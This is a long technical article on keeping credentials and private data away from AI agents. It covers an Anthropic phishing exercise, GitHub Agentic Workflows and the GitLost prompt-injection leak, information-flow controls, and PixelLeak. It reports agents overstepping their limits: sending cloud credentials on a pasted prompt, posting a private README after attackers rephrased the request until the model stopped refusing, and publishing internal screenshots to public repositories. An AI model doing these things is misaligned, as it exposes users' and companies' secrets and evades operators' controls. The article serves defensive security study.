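The Cowork attacker took files but not the user's credentials. An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 tested what an agent would do with credentials it could read. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code and asked them to run it. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 trials of the prompt.

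Anthropic points out that a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the instructions came from the user. It says a human contractor would have done the same. On a prompt-injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but a low success rate on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will handle instructions that a deceived user pastes in.

The 25 trials show that a model's judgement is a poor safeguard for a readable key, but they all used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate may not apply to other phishing prompts. Anthropic recommends keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request. Keeping the file out of reach protects the key more dependably, because the Cowork attack sent data out through an approved host.

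The prompt remained a risk after the exercise. Staff shared it in Slack, then realised that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. They added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Two ways to hold keys in Managed Agents

Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for long-running tasks. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an early design kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote, so a prompt injection could get them just by making the agent read its own environment. Anthropic decided that narrower tokens weren't enough, because their safety depends on assumptions about what a model can't do with limited access, and models keep improving. Anthropic instead moved the tokens out of the agent's reach in two ways.

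For git, the service uses a repository's token to clone the code and connect the local copy to GitHub, so the agent can run ordinary `git pull` and `git push` commands. *Managed Agents*, a republished copy of Anthropic's instructions for using the service, says that the token never enters the container and that a proxy adds it after the request leaves. Anthropic's post says the service wires the token into the local git settings, which could suggest that the sandbox does contain it.

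For other tools, the service keeps OAuth tokens in a vault. When the agent calls a tool through MCP, a proxy finds the token for that session and contacts the outside service.

| | Git | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | Ordinary git traffic | A tool name and arguments |
| What limits its access | The attached repository and the token's permissions | The available tools and the token's permissions |
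| Approval by default | None for shell commands | A person confirms each call |
| Harm still possible | Pushing malicious code | Harmful calls to permitted tools |

The git arrangement supports the two-way exchange that CapSeal's broker-run commands can't provide. Tool calls are easier to restrict because a schema can check each argument separately.

Under the approval defaults described in Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026), an agent can push code from the shell without asking. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* explains that the agent opens pull requests through GitHub's MCP server, and under the same defaults that call needs confirmation. Yet a push can be more dangerous than a pull request, because it may start automated jobs that have access to the repository's secrets.

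Pluto Security's researchers also found that, although they had approved only api.github.com, the sandbox's network token listed six other permitted hosts, including api.anthropic.com. They didn't report trying an attacker's key with api.anthropic.com. The service's proxy decrypted all outbound traffic, so it could in principle apply the same check as Cowork's.

Anthropic later added credential placeholders, much like OpenShell's, for command-line tools. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the placeholders don't work for Amazon cloud credentials like those in the phishing exercise, because the client computes a signature from the secret inside the sandbox. The documentation also doesn't describe any check that would reject an attacker's own key for an approved host.

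By default, the proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies as well as headers. A hijacked agent could therefore write the placeholder into a page on Notion, a document service. The proxy would insert the real key, Notion would save it as text, and the agent could read it back, because the proxy doesn't remove secrets from responses. Restricting replacement to headers would prevent this.

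## GitHub Agentic Workflows: structured writes and the GitLost leak

The brokers and proxies described so far decide on each request while the agent waits. GitHub Agentic Workflows instead holds an agent's changes until the agent finishes, and a separate job then decides which to make. The feature runs AI agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A developer describes a task in plain English, such as answering new bug reports, and a compiler turns the description into a workflow with fixed permissions. The feature first appeared in February 2026, according to SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, and GitHub (2026) announced a public preview in June. In July, security researchers showed that an agent in such a workflow could publish a private file in a comment the workflow allowed it to post.

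### An agent that can read but not write

In an ordinary Actions job, any program can read the job's keys because they are stored in environment variables and configuration files. For example, Microsoft (2026) found that the agent's file-reading tool in Anthropic's Claude Code action could open a system file containing the Anthropic API key. Anthropic fixed this by blocking access to such files.

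GitHub moved the keys out of the agent's container, as its *Under the hood* explained in March 2026. A proxy adds the key for the language model. A gateway in another container starts the MCP servers and holds their tokens, including the one for reading GitHub. A firewall limits the agent's other traffic.

None of the tokens available during the agent's run can change anything on GitHub. To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent calls a tool that only records the proposal, as one line of JSON in a file. GitHub calls these proposals safe outputs. After the agent exits, GitHub passes the file to a second job, which has write permission and can't be contacted by the agent. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) limits this job to the permissions its actions need, so a job that creates issues can't modify pull requests.

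### One comment from proposal to publication

Suppose a workflow answers new issues in a public repository. Someone reports that a program crashes on Windows, and the agent finds that a later version fixes the crash. It calls the `add_comment` tool, which records an entry like this one, modelled on an example from one of GitHub's pull requests:

```json
{"type": "add_comment", "body": "Version 2.3 fixes this crash. Please upgrade and try again."}
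```

The entry then goes through six steps:

1. Schema validation. The tool server compares the entry with a JSON schema. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, the server returns an error and the agent can correct the entry.
2. Handover. The agent exits. GitHub stores the file of entries, and the write job downloads it.
3. Count limit. The write job refuses entries beyond the limit for their type. The defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* are one comment and three added labels per run.
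4. Target check. The job refuses to write to another repository unless the workflow's author has explicitly allowed it.
5. Content cleaning. The job removes links to forbidden domains, text that could trigger commands, and strings that look like credentials.
6. API call. The job posts the comment with its own token and normally adds a footer that identifies the workflow and links to the run.

The agent never writes an HTTP request, so it can't exploit differences in how systems interpret encoded slashes or repeated headers, like those in the OpenShell examples. It also can't raise its own limits. The compiled workflow contains the configuration, and GitHub checks a hash of it before execution to detect later changes.

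An entry type is also narrower than a rule on method and path. The author can allow `add_comment` without working out which GitHub addresses accept comments or whether those addresses also accept something more dangerous.

### What the delay allows and rules out

The write job receives the complete list of requests, whereas a broker that answers each request immediately has to decide before later ones arrive. A payment broker that worked like the write job could detect the twenty $600 payments in the CapSeal example and refuse them all. GitHub also offers a staged mode, which shows what a workflow would do without doing it, so a person can review the whole batch.

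The delay also leaves time for an automated search for signs of an attack, but whether the search can stop a write depends on what the workflow does when the search fails. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the page for a July 2026 code change, shows an example from GitHub's own project. A threat-detection step produced no result, but because it was in warning mode, the workflow still opened its pull request and attached a request for manual review.

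The main drawback is that the agent can't see the result of an action and respond to it in the same run. For example, it can't open a pull request, wait for the project's automated tests and fix whatever fails, because the pull request doesn't exist until the agent has exited. The agent can run some tests in its own container first, because GitHub gives it access to the machine's compilers and other tools. But if a test runs only after someone opens a pull request, another workflow run has to deal with the failure. Likewise, if the agent asks a user a question, another run has to act on the answer.

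GitHub provides temporary identifiers for simple dependencies. An agent can propose a new issue, give it a name such as `aw_crash1`, and refer to that name in later entries. The write job replaces the name with the real issue number once the issue exists. This works when the agent needs only a reference to the result, but not when it has to read the result before choosing its next step.

A delayed action can also be out of date. A maintainer might close the issue while the agent is still working, and its answer would then appear on a closed issue.

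CapSeal's broker, by contrast, returns each HTTP response or command output immediately, so an agent can use the permitted commands to diagnose a fault step by step. But nobody can withdraw a request once the broker has sent it.

GitHub delays only the writes. The agent reads issues and files immediately, and what it reads can influence every proposal it makes.

### Reports of missing tools and data

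The specification requires every implementation to support seven types of entry, and four of them describe the agent's own run. An agent can use `missing_tool` to report that it lacks a tool the task needs, and `missing_data` to report that it lacks necessary information. It can use `noop` when a run needs no action, and `report_incomplete` when the work is unfinished.

For example, an agent might have to confirm that a new version works on a Mac but have no way to start a test there. It could record a `missing_tool` entry and exit. If it has to announce a release and nobody has supplied the version number, it should record `missing_data`.

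An honest agent can file one of these reports instead of inventing an answer or looking for a workaround. The reports also give the operator a record of lost expressiveness, which CapSeal's tests did not measure. The record would be incomplete, because an agent might fail without reporting it. A hijacked agent could also ask for a tool that serves the attacker, so a person should decide whether to add the tool, as with the rules that agents propose in OpenShell.

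An OpenShell agent can try again as soon as a developer approves its proposal. An agent that files a `missing_tool` entry gets no reply during its run, so the new tool can help only a later run.

### The GitLost demonstration

Noma Labs, the research arm of Noma Security, published the attack on 6 July 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It also had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

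The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as a routine request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. It included a request for the contents of README files. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched one README from a public repository and another from a private one, and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the issue also targeted a third, public repository that had no README.

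The attacker only had to be able to open an issue in the public repository and needed no access to the private one. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other workflow triggers.

The model at first refused the harmful request when it appeared alone, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The researchers tried variations, as an attacker could, until the model no longer treated the request as suspicious.

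The later checks had no clear reason to reject the comment:

| Check | What the check would find |
|---|---|
| Schema | A comment with a text body |
| Count limit | One comment |
| Target | The public issue that started the workflow |
| Content cleaning | Ordinary README text, unless it contained a forbidden link or something like a key |
| Write permission | Permission to comment, which the author had granted |

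GitLost followed the same route as Invariant Labs' 2025 demonstration, from a public issue to private data and back to a public page. The agent in that demonstration could write to GitHub directly, whereas the GitLost agent had no write token and a separate job posted its comment. This separation still limited the damage, because a hijacked agent could not have deleted a repository or changed its code.

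### A vulnerability or a misconfiguration

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured and blames the leak on excessive permissions and the failed refusal. Wing Security, a security vendor, also blames permissions and says the attacker exploited no software vulnerability.

The argument for calling the leak a misconfiguration is that someone had to grant the access. According to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow can read other repositories only with a personal access token that its owner supplies. GitHub also says in its description of the architecture that staging the writes doesn't protect against wrongly allocated permissions.

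But an organisation can have a good reason to grant this access. An agent that answers bug reports may need to check a related private project. GitHub's threat model assumed that an agent would try to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions", which fairly describes the GitLost comment. Yet the specification, published seven weeks before the attack, only partly covers this danger. Its examples of credential leakage involve keys and passwords, and its examples of crossing between repositories involve writing to the wrong repository. It does acknowledge that an agent might produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within its limits.

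Before the attack became public, GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* had already explained that the system labelled data from private repositories but did not yet stop it from reaching unauthorised places. Both explanations are partly right, because the operator's token made the leak possible and GitHub's design had no later check suited to catching it.

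Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to questions from the news site The Register and had not added a warning Noma proposed for the documentation. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* says GitHub later updated its documentation, but that Noma believes the design flaw remains.

Noma demonstrated the leak on its own repositories. Cross (2026) wrote in September, in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, that nobody had reported a confirmed case of real exploitation. Each leak of this kind would leave a public comment and a workflow log, so an organisation could search for one unless someone had deleted those records.

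### Why a schema can't recognise private text

Consider an agent that proposes this comment:

```json
{"type": "add_comment", "body": "Version 3 will drop support for Windows."}
```

The comment is helpful if the agent found the sentence in a public announcement, but it is a leak if the sentence came from a private plan. The entry is identical in both cases, so a schema must either accept it in both or reject it in both.

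A stricter schema could limit the comment to 200 characters or forbid links, but the sentence would still pass. Content filters have the same problem if they examine only the comment. They can recognise many keys by their distinctive format, but a business plan is ordinary prose.

A filter could compare each comment with the organisation's private files. That would catch the copied README in the demonstration, but a hijacked agent could evade the filter by summarising the file or translating it into French. To decide reliably, the broker needs to know what the agent read before writing the entry, and the entry doesn't contain that information.

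### Narrower read access

The simplest remedy is to keep private data away from an agent that answers strangers. GitHub's settings can limit the agent to public repositories:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    repos: "public"
```

With this setting, the agent could still read and obey the malicious issue, but it could not fetch the private README. The operator should also exclude the private repositories from the token's access, so that the protection doesn't depend on the filter alone.

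A wildcard such as `myorg/*` is less safe because it includes every repository in the organisation that the token can reach, public or private. GitHub's example of an automated maintenance workflow uses this setting to prevent unnecessary reads across repositories, but it excludes only other organisations. The private file leaked in GitLost came from the same organisation, so this setting alone would not have stopped the leak.

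How much narrow access limits an agent depends on its task. An agent that only sorts bug reports into categories may lose nothing. If it also has to check whether a private service depends on the faulty code, it needs to read that service's repository. An operator could leave that check to a person, or to a second workflow that posts only in private.

GitHub can also limit whose text the agent reads. Its integrity filter ranks content by the author's relationship to the repository and by any later approval from a maintainer:

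| Level | Content that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Code and pull requests that are already part of the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and new users with no history |

An agent that accepts only approved content would not see a stranger's issue, so the GitLost request would not reach it through GitHub's tools. But the agent also couldn't answer strangers' bug reports. For sorting issues, GitHub Next suggests the "unapproved" level, which an attacker might reach by first making a small, harmless contribution.

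Maintainers can raise an issue to the approved level with a label or an emoji reaction, if the workflow's author has enabled this. That would make the filter practical for public projects, but it depends on the maintainer recognising an attack. The GitLost issue looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and a busy maintainer might well approve it.

### Fixed replies and human review

An operator could also replace the free text with a list of fixed replies, such as a request for the version number or a link to the installation guide. The agent would choose a reply, and the write job would post the matching text. A workflow author could build this with GitHub's custom output jobs. A hijacked agent couldn't leak a README through one such choice, but it could still reveal a little by which reply it picked, as the earlier capacity calculation showed. For example, it could answer a yes-or-no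 question about a private project.

Fixed replies work for the first response to a bug report, where a project often needs the same few details, but not for questions that require an explanation, where a language model is most useful. Labels are another option for sorting issues by category without any free text.

Human review allows the workflow to keep the free text. Delayed execution makes review convenient, because the agent has already finished and doesn't have to wait for the reviewer. However, the public still has to wait for the answer, and the specification warns that manual approval can become a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation.

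A reviewer who sees only the proposed comment may, like the schema, fail to detect a leak, because the text of a private repository's README may not show where it came from. GitHub's gateway logs the agent's tool calls, so a review page could list the repositories the agent had read. A reviewer who saw a private repository on that list would know to check the comment more carefully.

### Rules that track where data came from

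Information-flow control makes that comparison automatically. The system attaches labels to data, combines them as an agent reads more, and checks them before the agent's output goes anywhere. Levi told SC Media that defences have to rely on architecture instead of filtering out the injection, for much the same reason that David C gave. Information-flow rules are an architectural defence of this kind because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

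GitHub Next describes a version based on sets. Let S be the set of private sources that may have influenced the agent, and D the set of private sources whose data a destination may receive. The system permits a write only if:

S ⊆ D

In GitLost, S contains the private repository `testlocal`, and D is empty because the public issue may receive no private data. S is not a subset of D, so the system refuses the comment. It also refuses a summary or translation of the README, because the label applies to everything the agent writes after reading it.

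GitHub's gateway now has two similar protections, and the July page describes how to turn them off. The first, `forcePublicRepos`, appears to restrict the agent to reading public repositories. The second checks whether the place the agent writes to is public. GitHub merged the code for these exceptions six days after Noma's post. The description of that change doesn't mention GitLost, and the gateway's specification had already defined both protections, so the change may not have been a response to the attack.

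A workflow's author can turn off both protections with one setting, but the compiler rejects this setting in strict mode, which *Under the hood* describes as the default. In strict mode, the author can still exempt individual tool servers from the second protection. During review, the developers added a check that rejects any exemption naming a server the workflow doesn't use.

Wrong labels can block legitimate work. An earlier version of GitHub's gateway labelled all job logs as secret, even those of public repositories, so an audit workflow couldn't read the public logs it was supposed to examine. The developers fixed this in March by basing the label on the repository's visibility.

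A correct label can also block a harmless comment. If the agent reads a private plan and then proposes "Thank you, we are looking into this", S still contains the private repository, so the rule can block the comment even though the plan had no effect on it.

### Flowsh

GitHub's posts explain its rules but don't report how many attacks the rules stop or how many tasks they block. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) measured both for a similar system. Flowsh applies information-flow rules to an agent's shell, where a single command can read many files and contact several servers.

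Flowsh doesn't try to predict what a command will do. It runs the command in a sandbox and monitors it:

1. The command starts with the label of everything already in the agent's context.
2. A monitor in the Linux kernel records each file that the command opens, and a proxy records each server it contacts. Flowsh adds their labels to the command's label.
3. The proxy checks every network request before sending it. This includes requests that only read a page, because the address itself can contain private data.
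4. Flowsh keeps file changes in a temporary layer. When the command ends, it applies them if the rules allow, or asks the user to approve or reject them together.
5. Flowsh attaches the final label to the output and to any changed files. The label on a file remains in later sessions.

Each label has two parts. One records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When Flowsh combines two labels, the result is untrusted if either part was untrusted, and its readers are only those on both lists:

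readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In the tests, a network request could go ahead without approval if all the data was trusted or if the destination was allowed to read it. In GitLost, the issue is untrusted but anyone may read it, while only staff may read the private README. Text that combines the two is untrusted and restricted to staff, so posting it publicly would require approval.

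The exception for trusted data lets an agent send a private file when no outsider could have influenced the decision. Even then, the agent can send the wrong file by mistake. Operators can remove the exception to catch such mistakes, but Kim and colleagues expect that to require more approvals.

### How much work Flowsh allowed

Kim and colleagues ran 17 office and software tasks three times each with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. They also built 19 attacks that hid instructions in emails, web pages and GitHub issues. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the planted text. This assumption makes the test demanding and avoids the weakness that Noma exploited, because the result doesn't depend on whether a model refuses the hidden instructions.

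They ran each defence with and without an approver. "Basic labels" in the table is a simpler form of information-flow control that treats the output of every shell command as untrusted and private.

| Defence | Tasks completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
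| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Basic labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

Flowsh stopped every attack without a person's help and completed more tasks than the other defences that did so. But it failed more than a third of the tasks that the lax sandbox completed. With an approver, it completed most of those tasks and requested approval far less often than the lax sandbox, which in that setting needed approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

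The losses were concentrated in one kind of task:

| Data the task needs | Runs completed with approver | Runs completed without approver |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

GitLost involved the combination in the last row. Under these rules, a workflow that reads strangers' issues alongside private code would often need a person's approval, even when nobody is attacking it. An operator may avoid many of these approvals by having one agent read the issues and another read the private code, if the work can be divided that way. The labels would combine again if the two agents exchanged more than very limited information.

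These tests used an ideal approver, which rejected every action that an attack had influenced and approved all others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Flowsh may help because it requests approval less often, and in 39 of 45 attack runs its first request concerned the attack itself. No one has tested whether the information in its requests helps people decide correctly.

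On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the lax sandbox. Flowsh completed 67.8% of the runs, and the lax sandbox completed 77.5%. In 21 of Flowsh's 86 failures, the task needed a program to keep running in the background, but Flowsh stops every program when the command that started it ends.

The monitoring also takes time. In tests of individual commands, each call took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens, partly because the agent needed extra instructions about labels. The delay would hardly matter for a workflow that answers bug reports.

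### Labels for a whole website or for one repository

Flowsh might still miss GitLost if the agent read GitHub through the shell, because it gives everything the shell receives from one server the same label. If the operator labels GitHub's API as public, a private README also counts as public, and the agent can post it anywhere. Labeling the API as private makes even a public issue count as private once the agent reads it.

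The destination rule has the same problem. An operator might allow private data to go to GitHub because the organisation keeps private repositories there. Public comments go to the same server, so the rule would also allow private data in public comments.

GitHub's gateway can make this distinction because it can determine which repository each tool call concerns and who can read that repository. In the Flowsh tests, a separate program similarly labelled the responses from MCP tools, so those tasks didn't depend on one label for the whole website. An operator who uses both tools and a shell has to prevent the agent from using the less precise route, for example by blocking the shell's access to GitHub.

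Precise labels also depend on what people put into a repository. GitHub's filter treats everything in a private repository as approved, but an employee might paste a stranger's email into a private issue. Any hidden instructions in that email would then have the same integrity level as a colleague's comment.

Rules about where data comes from don't check whether a comment is true or appropriate. An attacker could get an agent that reads only public data to post a comment telling users to install a malicious package. The comment would contain no private information, so the secrecy rule would allow it.

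## PixelLeak: what agents did when a tool lacked a function

An agent in a GitHub Agentic Workflow can file a `missing_tool` report when it lacks a tool and leave the problem to a person. *PixelLeak*, a report from the security company Glow dated 29 September 2026, describes coding agents that lacked a function and found another way to finish the task. Their workarounds put internal company images on the public internet, although nobody had attacked the agents.

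### Screenshots for a reviewer

In each case Glow investigated, a developer had an agent change how a program looked and reasonably asked it to show reviewers the screen before and after. The agents used `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, which could write text into a pull request but could not attach a picture. A person would have dragged the picture into the page in a browser. Some agents instead uploaded the screenshots to a new public repository so that a link in the private pull request could display them.

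Glow counted more than 13,000 internal images in more than 900 repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to a billing screen published a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the images showed a withdrawal screen for a named client.

In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. Developers often use one GitHub account for work and personal projects, so a login that can write to the company's repositories can also create personal ones. A security team that searches only the company's repositories won't find these images. Scanners that look for leaked passwords also tend to miss them, because most such scanners read only text.

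Developers at about a third of the organisations used gitshot, a small open-source program that uploads screenshots to a public repository by default. At several large organisations, the agent found gitshot by itself.

### The Minesweeper test

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the model Claude Opus 5. The agent had to change the header colour of a Minesweeper game in a private repository and show the result. In its recorded reasoning, the agent identified two obstacles. GitHub fetches the images in a pull request's description without logging in, so a picture stored in the private repository "shows up broken for reviewers". The agent also had to keep everything except `index.html` out of that repository. It concluded that only outside hosting would solve both problems, and created a public repository called `sweeper-demo/pr-assets` for the two screenshots.

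In the quoted reasoning, the agent never considers whether outsiders should see the images. It was also wrong that this was the only way. It could have told the developer that it couldn't attach the images, or put them in a second private repository and given the reviewers a link. Programmers had also found better methods. ecosyste.ms' *gh-attach* (2026) lists an extension from April that uploads images with the same visibility as the repository. In August, Sheldon (2026) showed in *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments* that GitHub's own image store accepted uploads from a script with an ordinary token. GitHub had not documented this, and Sheldon wasn't sure it was deliberate.

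### What the count can support

The test shows that one agent behaved this way in one setup. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that the agents in the real cases used several different models, which Glow has not named.

The totals are harder to assess because, according to The Hacker News, Glow has not published how it found or counted the images. Readers can't check how Glow decided that an image was internal, or that an agent and not a developer had uploaded it. The Hacker News also reports that Glow sells software that it says can stop such uploads. The published figures vary a little too. Glow's text gives more than 900 repositories and its page description more than 1,000, while the title of Corvin (2026), *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, gives a more exact number of companies.

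Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, reports that The Hacker News found about 130 public repositories created by gitshot and confirmed from the program's code that it makes repositories public by default. These findings independently support the mechanism, but the repositories cover only a small part of Glow's total.

Even an exact count would not show how often agents do this, because an agent that used a private route, or admitted that it couldn't attach the picture, left nothing public for Glow to find.

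### The same task through a broker

These agents used the developer's own GitHub login without a schema-checking broker, so PixelLeak is not evidence that such a broker works or fails. It shows what can happen when the intended tool lacks a function needed for a legitimate task and the agent has the authority to act in other ways.

Suppose a broker holds the GitHub token and is the agent's only way to use it. If the broker lets the agent write pull-request text but not create repositories, the agent can't publish the screenshots in a new repository. The reviewers don't get the screenshots either, so they have to run the new version themselves to see the change. If the operator adds an action that uploads an image to the private pull request, the reviewers can see the screenshots without the agent making them public.

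| Arrangement | Can the agent create a public repository? | Can reviewers see the images? |
|---|---|---|
| General token, no broker | Yes | Yes, and so can everyone else |
| Broker allows only pull-request text | No | No |
| Broker also allows image uploads | No | Yes |
| Broker allows only text, but the agent keeps a general token | Yes | Yes, and so can everyone else |

The upload action has to be narrow in the right place. In Sheldon's method, a program sends the file to uploads.github.com with a number that identifies the repository. According to GitHub's *Attaching files*, anyone can open a file attached in a public repository, while only people with access can open one attached in a private repository. If the agent chose the repository number, it could therefore publish a screenshot through an approved action. The broker should set that number itself and accept only a few values from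 the agent:

```json
{
  "pull_request": 41,
  "image": "iVBORw0KGgo...",
  "alt_text": "Header after the change"
}
```

The agent supplies the image as Base64 data rather than as a file name. If it supplied a file name, it might name a picture that only the broker's account can read, making the broker a confused deputy. The broker can't easily judge what the picture shows, so a screenshot with customer records would still reach everyone who can read the repository, possibly including contractors.

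### The broker as the only route

The last row of the table has the same result as the first. In the notation used earlier, an agent that can act only through the broker is limited to P ∩ B. If it also holds a token that permits the actions P′, it can do anything in:

(P ∩ B) ∪ P′

If the agent holds a general token for the same account, P′ equals P, so the union is P and the broker's rules don't limit what the agent can do. An image-upload action would still give an honest agent less reason to create a public repository, but a hijacked agent could ignore the broker and use the token.

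If an agent can reach a spare token, a strict broker may even be worse than a loose one, because it refuses more legitimate actions and so gives an honest agent more reasons to try the token. An operator who writes narrow schemas therefore has to be more careful about blocking ways around the broker.

The operator has to close several routes around the broker. `gh` may have a stored login from before the broker was installed, another tool may have its own GitHub token, and a browser on the same machine may still be logged in. An SSH key left in place for Git is a less obvious route. Git can't create a repository on GitHub, but once a public one exists, the agent can use the key to push more images to it. OpenSSH's destination constraints don't prevent this, because GitHub uses the same server and account name for every repository, but a deploy key for the one private repository would.

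An agent can sometimes upload an image without a credential. ClawKit's *github-image-hosting* describes a skill that uploads images to a free outside website, with no login, and then embeds them in pull requests. A broker that controls every use of the GitHub token cannot stop such an upload. The operator also needs a network rule that allows only known hosts, because too many websites accept images for the operator to block each one.

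An operator can test this condition by trying to create a public repository and upload a harmless image from the agent's environment without using the broker. Both attempts should fail.

### GitHub's attachment function

Developers had asked GitHub for image uploads in `gh` since 2020. GitHub (2026) added them on 1 September with version 2.99.0, about four weeks before Glow's report. The new `--attach` option uploads a local image or video and places it in the text:

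```
gh pr comment 41 --attach ./after.png
```

The user must have write access to the repository. At release, the option didn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, so agents there still had the old problem.

It also worked best with broad credentials. GitHub listed two kinds of token that could upload: the one `gh` stores when a user logs in, and the classic personal access token. The list did not include fine-grained tokens, which an owner can limit to certain repositories and permissions, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. A fine-grained token for the company's repository could not have created a repository in the developer's personal account, but by GitHub's list it couldn't attach a screenshot either. The release notes in Adaptiva's *GitHub CLI x86 Version 2.102.0* add one more token type for some users.

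A broker is useful in this situation. It can hold the broad token that the upload needs and give the agent only the upload.

The operator has to review new functions as GitHub adds them. GitHub's *Issue artifacts are now in public preview* (2026) announced in October that agents could attach plans, links and HTML files to an issue. A broker with only the image action would refuse these until the operator decided to allow them and wrote the rules.

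### Saved instructions

Adding a function to a tool doesn't change the instructions that agents already have. At one software company, agents began publishing review screenshots in early July. Glow reports that within a week, over a dozen of them had written the method into a skill for use on every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release.

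An agent that loads such a skill starts with the workaround, so it may never check whether `gh` can now attach images. The skill that ClawKit describes works similarly, since requests such as "add a screenshot to the PR" trigger it. Updating `gh` would not change either skill, so an operator also has to find and rewrite both.

Even without a skill, a model trained before September may still contain the outdated information that `gh` handles only text. Markovic (2026) wrote on 30 September, in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, that uploads worked only in the browser, which had stopped being true a month earlier.

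A safer version already exists in skills.sh's *github-image-upload*, which instructs the agent to use `--attach` and not to commit the screenshots to the repository. If the installed `gh` is too old, the agent should keep preparing the images and report which version it needs. Under its instructions, a request to upload an image doesn't authorise the agent to upgrade `gh`. This is good guidance for an honest agent, but it doesn't remove the permission to create a public repository. Heaton recommends requiring a person's approval for that and for publishing a gist (a shared snippet), pushing to a personal account or making a private repository public.

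### Reporting a missing function

`gh` had no option to attach images, but this was not a security restriction. An agent can't tell from a missing option whether someone deliberately left it out or nobody has built it. A broker's error messages can make the reason clear.

| Reason for the refusal | What the message should say | What an honest agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The request has a mistake | Which field has the wrong type | Correct it and try again |
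| The broker has no suitable action | That the function is missing, and how to report it | Finish the rest and report what is missing |
| The operator has forbidden the result | That the agent must not seek it by another route | Stop and ask a person |

The second message reveals little to an attacker, because the agent can usually see the list of available actions anyway.

A useful report must describe the agent's goal as well as the refused action. Suppose the Minesweeper agent had been behind a broker and had asked to create a repository. A log that recorded only "create repository: refused" might lead the operator to allow the action, which would restore the leak. A rule proposed by the agent, as in OpenShell, could be just as misleading if it granted access to GitHub's address for creating repositories. If the report included the goal "show two screenshots to the reviewers of pull request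 41", the operator would be more likely to add an image upload function.

Someone also has to act on the reports. Developers waited about six years for `gh` to attach images, while the workaround at the software company became a shared habit within a week. A company that runs its own broker could have built an upload action on the method Sheldon described instead of waiting for GitHub to change `gh`, although GitHub might have withdrawn that method without notice. If reports go unanswered, developers have a strong incentive to give the agent a general token, which would let it finish its work without going through the broker.
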